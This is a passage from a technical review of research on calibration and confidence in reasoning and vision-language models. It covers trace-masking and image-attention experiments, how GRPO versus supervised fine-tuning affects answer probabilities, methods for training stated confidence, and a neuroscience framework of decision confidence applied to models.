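The random control partly addresses this problem, since it contains just as many placeholders and recovered far less on OK-VQA. But many of the randomly masked tokens are words like "the", while the answer is often the most informative word in its sentence. Masking other nouns or numbers of similar importance would be a fairer control. A trace that concludes with a placeholder may also make a placeholder more likely as the final answer. That would lower the real answer's probability without reflecting doubt, and might be why entropy, which also depends on the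 other tokens, recovered less than sequence probability.

Researchers can also hide parts of a trace without changing its text. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) blocked the model's access to trace tokens inside the network, so every remaining token kept its position. They tested two versions of Qwen3-VL-4B, one of them trained to give calibrated confidence. Verbalised confidence fell modestly as they hid up to 75% of the trace, then rose again when they hid all of it, so it seems to depend only loosely on the trace. They didn't apply the method to answer probabilities, where it would remove the main doubt about the masking result.

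### Reading the probability partway through

Implicit answer conditioning also predicts how the probability should develop over the trace. To check this, Welch and colleagues cut Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's MathVista traces at successive points. At each cut, they added the tag that opens the answer and computed the probability of the answer that the full trace eventually gave. They then subtracted the probability of that same answer with no trace at all. The rise was nearly identical for answers that turned out right and answers that turned out wrong. (A later section covers a similar readout from truncated traces in Gemini.)

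Cutting the trace is an intervention, and it shows that the later text increases the probability of the final answer. Some increase was inevitable, though, because the tracked answer is by definition the one the trace ended on. It is more informative that the probability rises by a similar amount for right and wrong answers, but this comparison is correlational because the two groups consist of different questions. It also covers only the size of the rise, so the right answers could still have started and finished at higher probabilities.

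In text-only experiments, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that models were rarely locked into a wrong answer from the start. This happened in 1% to 3% of wrong responses from models without thinking and 12.4% from the thinking model. The thinking model climbed to its wrong answers gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. In the other models, sudden climbs were somewhat more common than gradual ones. If vision-language models behave similarly, removing a single sentence from a long trace may have little effect, because many earlier sentences have already pushed towards the same answer.

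Some evidence suggests that models retain information about correctness that the answer probability doesn't reflect. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports measurements of uncertainty-related activity inside Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, as it worked through science and maths questions. This activity started at similar levels in traces that ended in right and wrong answers. Near the end, it shifted sharply towards confidence in the correct traces but continued to indicate uncertainty in the incorrect ones. The wrong answers presumably came from harder questions, so the activity may partly track difficulty, but it would still help in deciding which answers to trust.

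Cutting a reasoning trace partway through and regenerating the rest can reveal similar information. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), correct answers reappeared after regeneration more often than wrong ones. But *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) reports that correct answers were not always more stable than wrong ones, and that models can become confident in a wrong answer very early.

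### Repeated rounds and planted answers

Welch and colleagues also tested an extreme version of the effect on 200 MathVista questions. They had Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct reason and answer as usual, then do so again several times with all its earlier traces and answers still in the context. The log-probability of the answer was clearly below zero in the first round but close to zero (a probability close to 1) after a single repetition.

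This experiment alters the context but has no control condition. The earlier answer is stated outright, so the result may mainly reflect the model's tendency to repeat itself. Welch and colleagues say the model doesn't become more accurate over the rounds, but they don't report accuracy for each round. Placing a different answer in the earlier turns would show whether any stated answer has this effect, or only one that the model's own reasoning supports.

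*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) describes a related experiment on a text-only model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers chose 90 points in its maths traces where it already had the right answer. At each point, they inserted a statement that there had been an error and that the correct answer was some other number, then let the model continue reasoning. It reached the right answer in 93.6% of cases, compared with 94.4% without the insertion, and adopted the planted answer in 5.0%.

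So an answer's presence in the context doesn't determine the outcome if the model can keep reasoning. This doesn't contradict implicit answer conditioning, which concerns the probability of the answer the trace has converged on. The planted sentence was also the kind of off-policy edit that Macar and colleagues found models often ignore. Still, the result suggests that mentioning an answer has an effect mainly when the mention is part of reasoning that supports the answer.

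### Mentions and length

In their remaining tests, Welch and colleagues measured correlations in unaltered traces. The more often a trace mentioned the final answer, the higher the answer's probability tended to be, across all datasets and prompted models. This also held among wrong answers alone. Consistency and self-reported confidence showed almost no such relationship. Longer traces were associated with lower confidence on every score, after controlling for correctness.

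The opposite signs suggest that trace length doesn't explain the correlation with mentions. A longer trace has more room to mention the answer, so if length were the explanation, both correlations would have the same sign. Difficulty is harder to rule out. On an easy question, a model may name the answer at once, repeat it and be confident for good reason, while a hard question may lead to a long trace with several candidates and little repetition. Looking only at wrong answers removes some of this difference, but not all of it, since the model may settle on some wrong answers as quickly as it does on the answers to easy questions.

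Question difficulty also confounds the correlation between trace length and confidence. Harder questions get longer traces and lower confidence, so the correlation would be negative even if longer reasoning on any given question raised the model's confidence. The negative correlation is evidence against length explaining why some answers get higher probabilities than others, but it doesn't show how longer reasoning by the same model on the same question would affect its confidence.

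### Fading attention to the image

All these mechanisms could operate in a text-only model. A vision-language model might also become overconfident because it relies less on the picture as it reasons. When it generates a token, it uses attention to weight the earlier tokens, and these weights add up to 1. The number of image tokens stays fixed while the text grows, so the image's share of attention tends to shrink.

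Raghu and Pandev measured this shrinkage with the same models and questions as in their entropy comparison. Annotators drew boxes around the parts of each image needed to answer the question. Raghu and Pandev then recorded attention at five points in the trace and two in the answer, using the six layers of each model that best located relevant regions. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on MMMU-Pro, the image received 9.9% of the attention at the start of the trace and 0.9% at the end of the answer. Attention to the boxed regions fell in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 57% to 91% according to their detailed results.

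They also tested whether fading attention to the image matters more when the model is confident. Their regression predicted correctness from the average entropy over the whole response, the attention to the image over the trace, the product of the two, and the response length. In two of the three models, confident responses on MMMU-Pro with little attention to the image were wrong more often than either signal alone would predict. The estimates are imprecise (for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the coefficient was −0.61, with a 95% interval from −1.36 to −0.14). The pattern did not appear on MathVista, perhaps because a model can read the numbers off a figure early and do the rest in text.

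This study does measure confidence, but over the entire response rather than the answer alone. It doesn't test whether lower attention makes a model more confident, and Raghu and Pandev describe their attention results as correlational.

The other main study of this effect, *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025), measured only accuracy. The researchers stopped three reasoning models at points along their traces and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on perception, it fell by more than two percentage points from its peak. GPT-5 classified 55% of the errors by Vision-R1, one of the three models, as perception errors. In 32% of those, Vision-R1 had answered correctly at an earlier stopping point.

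The 32% figure is generous, because one correct answer at any stopping point was enough to count. On yes/no questions, a model that switches between answers will often give the right one at some point by chance. Tian and colleagues call the decline "visual forgetting", but they show the fall in attention for only one example. Their better evidence is that showing the model the image again at four points in the trace raised final accuracy by around 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning. They then developed VAPO, a training method that rewards a model for correctly judging statements about the image at points throughout its trace. None of these experiments measured confidence.

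A model can pay little attention to the image and still have the information it needs. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) deleted all the image tokens from the model's memory partway through its response. Deletion after 50 tokens cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the visual logic benchmark LogicVista from 50.9% to 34.4%, but deletion after 200 tokens cut it only to 49.1%. The larger 32B model still lost more than five points at 200 tokens. On HallusionBench, the 8B model lost no accuracy even with deletion after 50 tokens.

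Some of the losses at 200 tokens were small because the responses had already finished. But the results suggest that models often extract what they need early and store it in the text and in their internal states, which makes forgetting a less convincing explanation for errors in general. Forgetting could still make confidence less reliable, because a trace can record that a line is 3 inches long without recording that its edge was blurred. Sammani and Deligiannis measured only accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show whether this happens.

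Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, come closest to connecting the image with the answer probability. They kept each trace fixed, replaced the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one, and recomputed the scores of the answer options, which add up to 1 for each question. They measured the image's support for an option as the option's score with the real image minus its average score with the substitutes. On questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong, the image's support for the correct option grew from 0.036 before the trace to 0.074 after it, while its support for the chosen wrong option fell from 0.026 to 0.015. The image still shifted the probabilities in the right direction, but the model ranked the wrong option first.

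Pan and colleagues then shifted some of the model's attention, as it answered, from the text tied to its current answer to relevant parts of the image, without changing the trace. Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 2.6 points. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the full method raised accuracy by 3.2 points. Shifting attention to random parts of the image raised it by only 0.4, and reducing attention to the answer-related text without increasing attention to the image raised it by 1.0.

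These results fit implicit answer conditioning well, since they show text about the answer competing with visual evidence at the point where the probability is read. The method also widened the correct option's lead over the strongest wrong one by an average of 0.066. But Pan and colleagues didn't test whether the adjusted probabilities better separated right answers from wrong ones, and a method that improves accuracy could still leave the remaining wrong answers with probabilities as high as before.

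## How training shapes the answer probability

The experiments that mask words in a trace or swap the image don't change the model's weights, so they can't show how training affects the answer probability. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning the same text-only models either on the correct answers or by reinforcement learning with a reward for being right.

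### Why one objective favours calibration and the other doesn't

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a question $x$ with its correct answer $c^*$ and minimises the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\log p_\theta(c^* \mid x)$$

Suppose there is a group of two-option questions that the model can't tell apart, and A is correct on 70% of them. If the model gives A a probability of $q$ on every question, its average loss is

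$$-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q)$$

The expected loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it is 0.611. At $q = 0.99$ it rises to 1.389, because the loss is very large on the 30% of questions where A is wrong. Minimizing the loss therefore moves the probability towards how often A is actually correct.

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model writes a complete output and receives 1 if the final answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. On the same group of questions, a model that answers A with probability $q$ can expect a reward of

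$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

The expected reward rises linearly with $q$, so the best value of $q$ is 1. A model that answered A with the calibrated probability of 0.7 would sometimes sample B and receive an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.70 for always answering A. Likewise, if traces that conclude A are right 70% of the time, the reward is highest when the model always answers A after them.

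Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) formalize this for whole outputs in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They claim that any optimum puts all the probability on a single correct output, because the expected reward is linear in the outputs' probabilities. This is slightly too strong, since splitting the probability among several correct outputs gives the same expected reward. Certainty is also fine on questions the model has learned to solve, but it becomes a problem when it carries over to questions the model gets wrong.

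The algorithm in most of these studies is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimisation). It samples a group of $G$ outputs for each question, scores them, and gives each output an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If 24 of 32 outputs are right, each right one gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. GRPO then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right)$$

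where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and the clipping keeps each update small. Every token in an output shares one advantage, including the answer token. A correct output thus pushes its answer probability up whether it was already too high or not.

### What happened to accuracy and calibration

Yaldiz and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 questions per task. The tasks were CommonsenseQA, which has five-option multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI's moderation dataset, where the model labels a message "safe" or "unsafe". They also tested the models on two datasets not used in training, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and XSTest (a test for exaggerated caution). They measured confidence as the probability of the final answer token. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent and then ECE. The last column shows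 results for a version of GRPO that they modified to improve the probabilities.

| Dataset and model | Base | Supervised | GRPO | Modified GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, 1.7B | 67.5 / 0.299 | 68.6 / 0.074 | 73.7 / 0.244 | 73.7 / 0.160 |
| CommonsenseQA, 4B | 77.0 / 0.210 | 79.1 / 0.088 | 81.8 / 0.170 | 79.2 / 0.129 |
| CommonsenseQA, 8B | 80.5 / 0.168 | 81.3 / 0.060 | 83.8 / 0.148 | 82.4 / 0.106 |
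| OpenBookQA, 1.7B | 78.8 / 0.190 | 79.2 / 0.046 | 86.2 / 0.115 | 88.3 / 0.053 |
| OpenBookQA, 4B | 88.4 / 0.107 | 89.8 / 0.048 | 92.8 / 0.067 | 93.7 / 0.019 |
| OpenBookQA, 8B | 91.6 / 0.072 | 91.8 / 0.043 | 94.4 / 0.049 | 95.6 / 0.018 |
| OpenAI moderation, 1.7B | 82.2 / 0.162 | 83.7 / 0.035 | 87.8 / 0.122 | 88.6 / 0.087 |
| OpenAI moderation, 4B | 74.1 / 0.243 | 87.5 / 0.053 | 89.0 / 0.110 | 89.6 / 0.071 |
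| OpenAI moderation, 8B | 81.8 / 0.173 | 88.1 / 0.039 | 88.8 / 0.107 | 88.5 / 0.071 |
| XSTest, 1.7B | 74.9 / 0.230 | 76.0 / 0.119 | 79.8 / 0.202 | 80.0 / 0.155 |
| XSTest, 4B | 80.9 / 0.182 | 86.2 / 0.083 | 87.8 / 0.122 | 87.6 / 0.089 |
| XSTest, 8B | 83.6 / 0.155 | 86.8 / 0.068 | 86.2 / 0.135 | 88.7 / 0.064 |

GRPO had higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but supervised fine-tuning had lower ECE in all 12. GRPO lowered ECE relative to the base model, mostly by raising accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, GRPO raised the 1.7B model's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points and lowered its ECE by 0.055. For a model that is overconfident throughout, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. That sum was about 0.97 before GRPO and 0.98 after.

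The overconfidence in this experiment therefore predated GRPO, probably in part because Qwen3's developers had also used reinforcement learning. Ma, Wen and colleagues come closer to observing the change during training. They ran GRPO on Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off, and average confidence on a set of competition maths problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. (They define confidence as the sequence probability, but presumably normalised it or used only the answer, since the raw probability of a full response would be close to 0.) Across five maths benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and ECE improved from 0.311 to 0.248, but AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749.

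### Separating the training method from the trace

The comparison by Yaldiz and colleagues is seriously confounded because their supervised model answers directly, while their GRPO model reasons first. Either the training objective or the reasoning trace could explain why one has an ECE of 0.074 and the other 0.244, and the trace probably also explains some of the GRPO model's higher accuracy.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) help separate the effect of GRPO from the effect of reasoning traces. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO on identical data. On their four classification tasks, GRPO gave a reward only if the output exactly matched the label, which leaves little room for a trace. On CommonsenseQA, ECE was 0.196 before training, 0.014 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.189 after GRPO. GRPO therefore leaves a model overconfident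 even when it answers directly. Supervised fine-tuning was also more accurate here (83.5% against 80.2%), so GRPO's lead in the other study may well have come from its traces.

Xie and colleagues sorted the CommonsenseQA answers into ten equal groups by confidence. After GRPO, average confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine of the groups, although accuracy in those groups ranged from 54% to 98%. After supervised fine-tuning, the least confident group had an average confidence of 0.455 and an accuracy of 45.9%. The GRPO model's confidence scores still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.847 for the supervised model.

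They write in their abstract that GRPO "degraded confidence reliability", but this is true only in comparison with supervised fine-tuning. Averaged over the four classification tasks, ECE fell from 0.165 to 0.139 under GRPO, and AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.778. As in the study by Yaldiz and colleagues, the starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so these results are better evidence that GRPO fails to fix overconfidence than that GRPO causes it.

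Reinforcement learning can produce calibrated probabilities if the reward scores them against real outcomes. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The model stated its prediction as a percentage, and the reward was the log-probability this percentage assigned to the actual outcome (the negative of the cross-entropy loss). Training with PPO or RLOO gave an ECE of about 0.04, while standard GRPO gave 0.292.

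GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards caused the overconfidence. When most of the sampled predictions are above 50%, their rewards are more spread out if the event doesn't happen than if it does. Dividing by the spread therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than it shrinks the reward for being right, and the predictions rise further. Without the division, GRPO's ECE was 0.036. This flaw is separate from the problem with right-or-wrong rewards, which would push even a perfect optimiser towards certainty.

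### Does the answer token only copy the trace?

To explain why GRPO doesn't improve calibration, Yaldiz and colleagues checked whether the base models produce any reasoned outputs with well-calibrated answer probabilities, which reinforcement learning could learn to favour. They sampled 64 outputs per training question and counted how many gave the final answer a probability above 0.99. On CommonsenseQA, the share was 97.6% for the 1.7B model, 98.9% for the 4B and 99.9% for the 8B. On the moderation data, it was 99.8%, 94.6% and 97.2%. They conclude that GRPO can't improve calibration because it has no calibrated outputs to reinforce.

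The numbers are striking, but the explanation seems incomplete. A right-or-wrong reward would not favour the more cautious outputs even if there were plenty of them, because a correct answer receives the same reward whether its probability is 0.7 or 0.99. Yaldiz and colleagues more or less acknowledge this in an appendix, where they expect GRPO to push a well-calibrated probability of 0.7 upwards.

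Lack of variety is a bigger obstacle for verbalised confidence than for the answer probability. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reward-based training learns only from the confidence values the model happens to produce. A model has to write "60%" sometimes before a reward can encourage it. The answer probability doesn't have this limit because a loss can adjust it directly.

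Yaldiz and colleagues propose that nearly all the probabilities are so extreme because the answer token merely extracts a decision already made in the trace. To test this, they took questions that a model had answered with a confidence close to 1, replaced each trace with one written for a different question in the same dataset, and had the model answer again. They chose replacement traces that had led to a different answer.

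| Share of answers that switched to the new trace's answer | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 92.2% | 96.9% | 99.4% |
| OpenAI moderation | 100.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |

The models switched to the new answer and again gave it a probability close to 1. This demonstrates implicit answer conditioning more directly than the masking experiment by Welch and colleagues, because it changes the answer the trace points to while keeping the question the same. The trace was not about the question, but this mismatch had almost no effect on the answer or the confidence in it.

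The test has gaps. A trace for the wrong question differs from the model's own writing about as much as an edit can, and the model may treat it as an instruction. Because all the traces ended in a definite conclusion, the swap shows that a stated conclusion is enough to produce near-certainty, but not that the answer probability would stay that high if a trace expressed doubt. Traces that stop before concluding or end undecided would help test this. The result also may not hold for other model families, since every model tested was a Qwen3, and on yes/no questions about images a GLM thinking model kept more of the signal than a Qwen one did.

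### Retraining the answer token

If the reward can't calibrate the answer token, something else has to. The modified GRPO of Yaldiz and colleagues works as follows:

1. Sample a group of reasoned outputs and score them 1 or 0, as usual.
2. Apply the GRPO update to every token except the answer token, whose advantage becomes 0.
3. Apply a cross-entropy loss to the answer token. If the answer was right, the target is a probability of 1 on that answer. If it was wrong, the target is an equal probability for every option.
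4. Multiply this loss by a small weight, $\lambda = 0.001$, and add it to the GRPO loss.

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRPO}} - \lambda \sum_{c \in C} q(c)\,\log p_\theta(c \mid x, y_{<d})$$

Here $C$ is the set of options, $q$ is the target and $y_{<d}$ is everything the model wrote before its answer. The target for wrong answers is uniform because Yaldiz and colleagues didn't want the answer to contradict the trace. If the loss pushed a wrong answer's probability below that of the other options, the model might conclude B in its trace and then answer A.

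That choice builds in some overconfidence. Suppose traces of a certain kind are right with a probability of $p$. The loss is then lowest when the model gives their conclusion the average of the two targets:

$$p + \frac{1-p}{|C|}$$

With $p = 0.7$, this is 0.76 for five options and 0.85 for two. Always using the correct label as the target would remove the bias. The answer would then contradict the trace only where another option is correct more often than the one such traces reach.

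The change lowered ECE relative to GRPO in all 12 rows of the table, by as much as 0.084. ECE also fell on the two datasets the models hadn't trained on, dropping below 0.02 for the 4B and 8B models on OpenBookQA. Accuracy sometimes fell slightly, as on CommonsenseQA, where the 4B model lost 2.7 points and the 8B model lost 1.4. Supervised fine-tuning still had a clearly lower ECE on both datasets used for training.

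Ranking improved as well, at least on the moderation tasks, the only ones with reported AUROC. For the 1.7B model on OpenAI's data, AUROC was 0.567 after GRPO and 0.779 after the modified version. The gain was tiny for the 8B model (0.766 to 0.772), but AUROC rose in all six comparisons. If a loss on one token can make the probability separate right answers from wrong ones, the question and trace must contain information about whether the answer is right, and the model can learn to express it in that probability. Extraction, in which the model copies the trace's conclusion, therefore seems to be a tendency that training can change, although Yaldiz and colleagues call it an inherent property of the task in their appendix.

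Raising $\lambda$ to 0.005 cut the 1.7B model's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.160 to 0.043 with almost the same accuracy, but increased its ECE on OpenBookQA from 0.053 to 0.096. A simpler method, penalising GRPO for diverging from the base model, hardly helped (ECE fell from 0.244 to 0.231), as expected, since the base model is also overconfident. Rescaling after training also lowers GRPO's ECE, so calibration can be improved without retraining.

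All these results are probably somewhat inflated, because Yaldiz and colleagues chose which training checkpoint to report by its performance on the test set. The models are also small, and the answers are always a single token. Still, training made the answer probability itself a more informative confidence signal, without changing how it is read.

### Training the model to state its confidence

Most training for calibration leaves the answer token alone and teaches the model to write a confidence level next to its answer. CALIBER, the method of Finlay and colleagues, has the model write one number before it reasons and another after it answers. The target $t$ for the first is the share of sampled outputs that solve the question, and for the second it is whether this particular output was right (1 or 0). Each stated number $s$ earns a reward of

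$$1 - (s - t)^2$$

With squared error, as with cross-entropy, a model gets the highest average reward by stating the actual chance that its answer is right, such as 0.7 for a kind of answer that is right 70% of the time. Finlay and colleagues also dropped the division by the standard deviation.

After ordinary right-or-wrong training, a 7-billion-parameter model's stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers to held-out maths problems only about as well as chance (AUROC 0.502, ECE 0.211). With CALIBER, the confidence stated after the answer had an AUROC of 0.806 and an ECE of 0.028, and accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 78.9% after ordinary training. A 30-billion-parameter model improved by similar amounts.

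Swapping the two targets tested whether their assignment matters. It didn't for the 7B model on the maths problems, where ECE was 0.024 with the targets swapped. On three other question sets, the matched targets gave a lower ECE than the swapped ones at both model sizes. Even with matched targets, the models were still unreliable on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions that both models got right only 5% of the time, with ECEs of 0.296 and 0.399.

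The early estimate was hard to train because its target is the same for every output to a question. Its reward therefore varied little within a group, and the other rewards outweighed it. The estimates collapsed to a handful of values unless Finlay and colleagues trained them alone at the start, for 400 of the 500 steps in the 7B model. This lack of variety makes verbalised confidence difficult to train by sampling.

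CALIBER replaces the answer probability with stated confidence numbers. Its rewards act on those numbers, while the reward for correct answers still pushes the probability of the answer tokens towards 1, so a CALIBER model's answer probability is probably as saturated as before.

Ma, Wen and colleagues argue that a separate confidence number is needed because accuracy and calibration conflict. If a model tends to be more confident in its right outputs, making those outputs more likely also raises its average confidence, which an overconfident model needs to lower. Their proof treats accuracy as fixed in the calibration term, although a gain in accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. Their method gives the reasoning and the stated confidence separate rewards, each applied only to its own tokens. On the five maths benchmarks, it reached an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE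 of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR, an earlier method that uses one combined reward for all tokens.

The conflict may be milder than this suggests. In Finlay and colleagues' own setup, RLCR lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points for the 7B model and 0.7 points for the 30B model.

### Training confidence in what the model sees

A vision-language model can misread an image and then reason correctly from the mistake. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) therefore train models to state two confidence levels, one for their reading of the image and one for their reasoning. The method combines the two using the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower score. For example, a visual confidence of 0.2 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9 give 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.55.

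The combined score earns a squared-error reward against the correctness of the answer. The visual score needs a target of its own, but nobody has labelled whether each description of an image is right. Xiao and colleagues use a stand-in. They compute how much the token probabilities of the description change when they mask 80% of the image ($D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and how uncertain those tokens are on average ($H$, their entropy):

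$$S_{\mathrm{vis}} = \log D_{\mathrm{KL}} - \log H$$

A high value means the description depends on the image and the model generated it with little uncertainty. The method rescales the value to between 0 and 1 and uses it as the target. When an output is wrong, training also penalises tokens with low visual certainty more heavily.

Averaged over 13 benchmarks, the stated confidence of Qwen3-VL-4B had an ECE of 0.421 before training, 0.167 with RLCR and 0.098 with VL-Calibration. AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.694 with RLCR and 0.763 with VL-Calibration, and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 70.4% and 72.7%, respectively. For the 8B model, ECE fell from 0.401 to 0.071. Asking for two scores without a visual target barely changed ECE relative to RLCR (0.164 vs. 0.167), so the further gain with VL-Calibration came from the extra supervision.

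In the most informative test, removing the images from a set of visual maths problems lowered average confidence from 0.83 to 0.22 in the VL-Calibration model, but only from 0.94 to 0.53 with RLCR and from 0.93 to 0.70 in the original model. On the exam questions of MMMU-Pro, the trained 4B model was still badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.335. VL-Calibration also replaces the answer probability. It uses only the token probabilities of the image description, and only during training.

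Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, train the token probabilities themselves. Their confidence-driven reinforcement learning shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B each image twice, once intact and once with noise over the important regions. The confidence score $C$ averages a measure of how sharply peaked the token distribution is over the whole response, trace included. The reward for confidence is

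$$\alpha \tanh(\beta\,\Delta C) \pm C_{\mathrm{norm}}$$

where $\Delta C$ is the confidence with the intact image minus the confidence with the noisy one, and $C_{\mathrm{norm}}$ is the normalised confidence, which counts as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong.

The first term had the intended effect. On the Math-Vision benchmark, noise lowered the score by 0.32 before training and by 1.39 afterwards (typical scores are around 15 to 17). Calibration changed little. ECE fell from 0.646 to 0.622, a smaller change than the 3.4-point gain in accuracy, and AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.594.

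The second term explains why. If answers of some kind are right with probability $p$, the expected reward is $(2p-1)\,C_{\mathrm{norm}}$, which is again linear in $C_{\mathrm{norm}}$. The model therefore does best with maximum confidence whenever $p$ is above one half and minimum confidence whenever it is below. The term can teach the model to separate likely successes from likely failures, but not to report 0.7 when it is right 70% of the time. Of the three methods, this one comes closest to correcting the answer probability, but it trains an average over the whole response, in which a short answer after a long trace has very little weight.

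## Perceptual experiments on what the signal represents

Calibration and ranking measure how well the answer probability predicts correctness, but not what it represents. It could reflect the evidence for an answer, or something that merely tends to accompany right answers. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish these possibilities with a theory from neuroscience. They used very simple images, in which they could control exactly how much evidence there was for each answer.

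### Statistical decision confidence

Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs (2016), in *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence*, define confidence as the probability that a choice is correct, given the evidence available inside the decision-maker. Suppose an observer has to decide which of two patches has higher contrast. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference, positive when the right patch has more contrast and negative when the left one does. The observer has only a noisy version of it:

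$$d = \Delta + \epsilon$$

The sign of the decision variable $d$ gives the choice. The size of $d$ determines the chance that the choice is right, because noise can easily turn a small positive difference into a small negative one but rarely into a large negative one. Kumaran and colleagues test four predictions of this model, which they call signatures. The numbers here are for normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

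1. Choices follow the evidence. The observer is right with probability $\Phi(|\Delta|)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 50% when the patches are equal, 69% at a strength of 0.5 and 98% at a strength of 2.
2. The decision variable follows the evidence too. Its average over many images is $\Delta$, so it should rise steadily from strong evidence for "left" to strong evidence for "right".
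3. The size of $d$ predicts correctness even among equally difficult images. At a given strength, the chance of being right is $1/(1+e^{-2|\Delta||d|})$. At a strength of 0.5, this is 55% when $d$ has a size of 0.2 and 88% when it has a size of 2.
4. As the evidence gets stronger, the size of $d$ rises on right answers but falls on wrong ones.

The fourth prediction is the least intuitive. At a strength of 2, an error occurs only if the noise is below −2. Noise that low is rare and usually only slightly below −2, so $d$ is usually just below zero. At a strength of 0.5, the noise only has to be below −0.5, and it is often well below that, which puts $d$ further below zero.

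| Strength of evidence | Right answers | Average size of $d$ when right | Average size of $d$ when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

Plotted against strength, the last two columns start at the same point and spread apart, like an X folded in half, so researchers call the pattern the folded X. The probability of being right also rises with the size of $d$. For an observer who knows that strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2 are equally common but not which one the current image has, the probability should be 0.74 when $d$ has a size of 0.64, and 0.65 when it has a size of 0.37. The observer should therefore be less confident in errors on easy images than in errors on hard ones.

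In *Signatures of a statistical computation in the human sense of confidence*, Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs (2016) had five people judge which ear was hearing faster clicks and rate their confidence from 1 to 5, over 22,427 trials. As the difference in click rate grew, confidence rose on right answers and fell on wrong ones. The same happened when 27 untrained people judged which of two countries had more inhabitants.

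The theory also predicts an average confidence of 0.75 when there is no evidence, if all evidence strengths are equally common and range from impossible to easy. Kumaran and colleagues didn't test this prediction, which wouldn't have applied to their images because they deliberately included more of the difficult ones.

### Varied images in place of noise

A language model with fixed weights computes the same logits every time it is given the same image, whereas a person may perceive the image slightly differently each time. Kumaran and colleagues therefore introduced noise by making many images with the same strength of evidence and varying details that shouldn't matter. They treated the answer-logit difference as a possible readout of $d$.

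In the contrast task, the model saw two patches of random visual noise side by side and chose the one with higher contrast. Each trial used newly generated noise. The answers were the letters M and V, and Kumaran and colleagues swapped their meanings on half the trials so that a preference for one letter wouldn't be mistaken for a preference for one side.

In the size task, the model chose the larger of two circles, one above the other, whose positions shifted by up to 6 pixels. In the shape task, it judged whether a square with rounded corners was more angular or more round, while the shape's position and size varied slightly. Shapes near the middle of this range have no objectively correct answer, so Kumaran and colleagues placed the boundary where each model was equally likely to give either answer. An "error" here is therefore a departure from the model's own usual boundary.

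### Results for direct answers

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B answered directly. Gemma 4 can reason, but the prompt asked for a single letter or word.

Qwen's choices followed the evidence in all three tasks, and its logit difference rose almost linearly with the strength of the evidence. On the contrast task, evidence strength alone predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.907 for the size of the logit difference and 0.926 for the two combined. In every task, among images with similar evidence strength, answers with a larger logit difference were still more likely to be correct.

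Qwen also showed the folded X in every task. When the contrast difference grew by 0.1, the size of the logit difference rose by about 0.81 on right answers and fell by about 0.11 on wrong ones.

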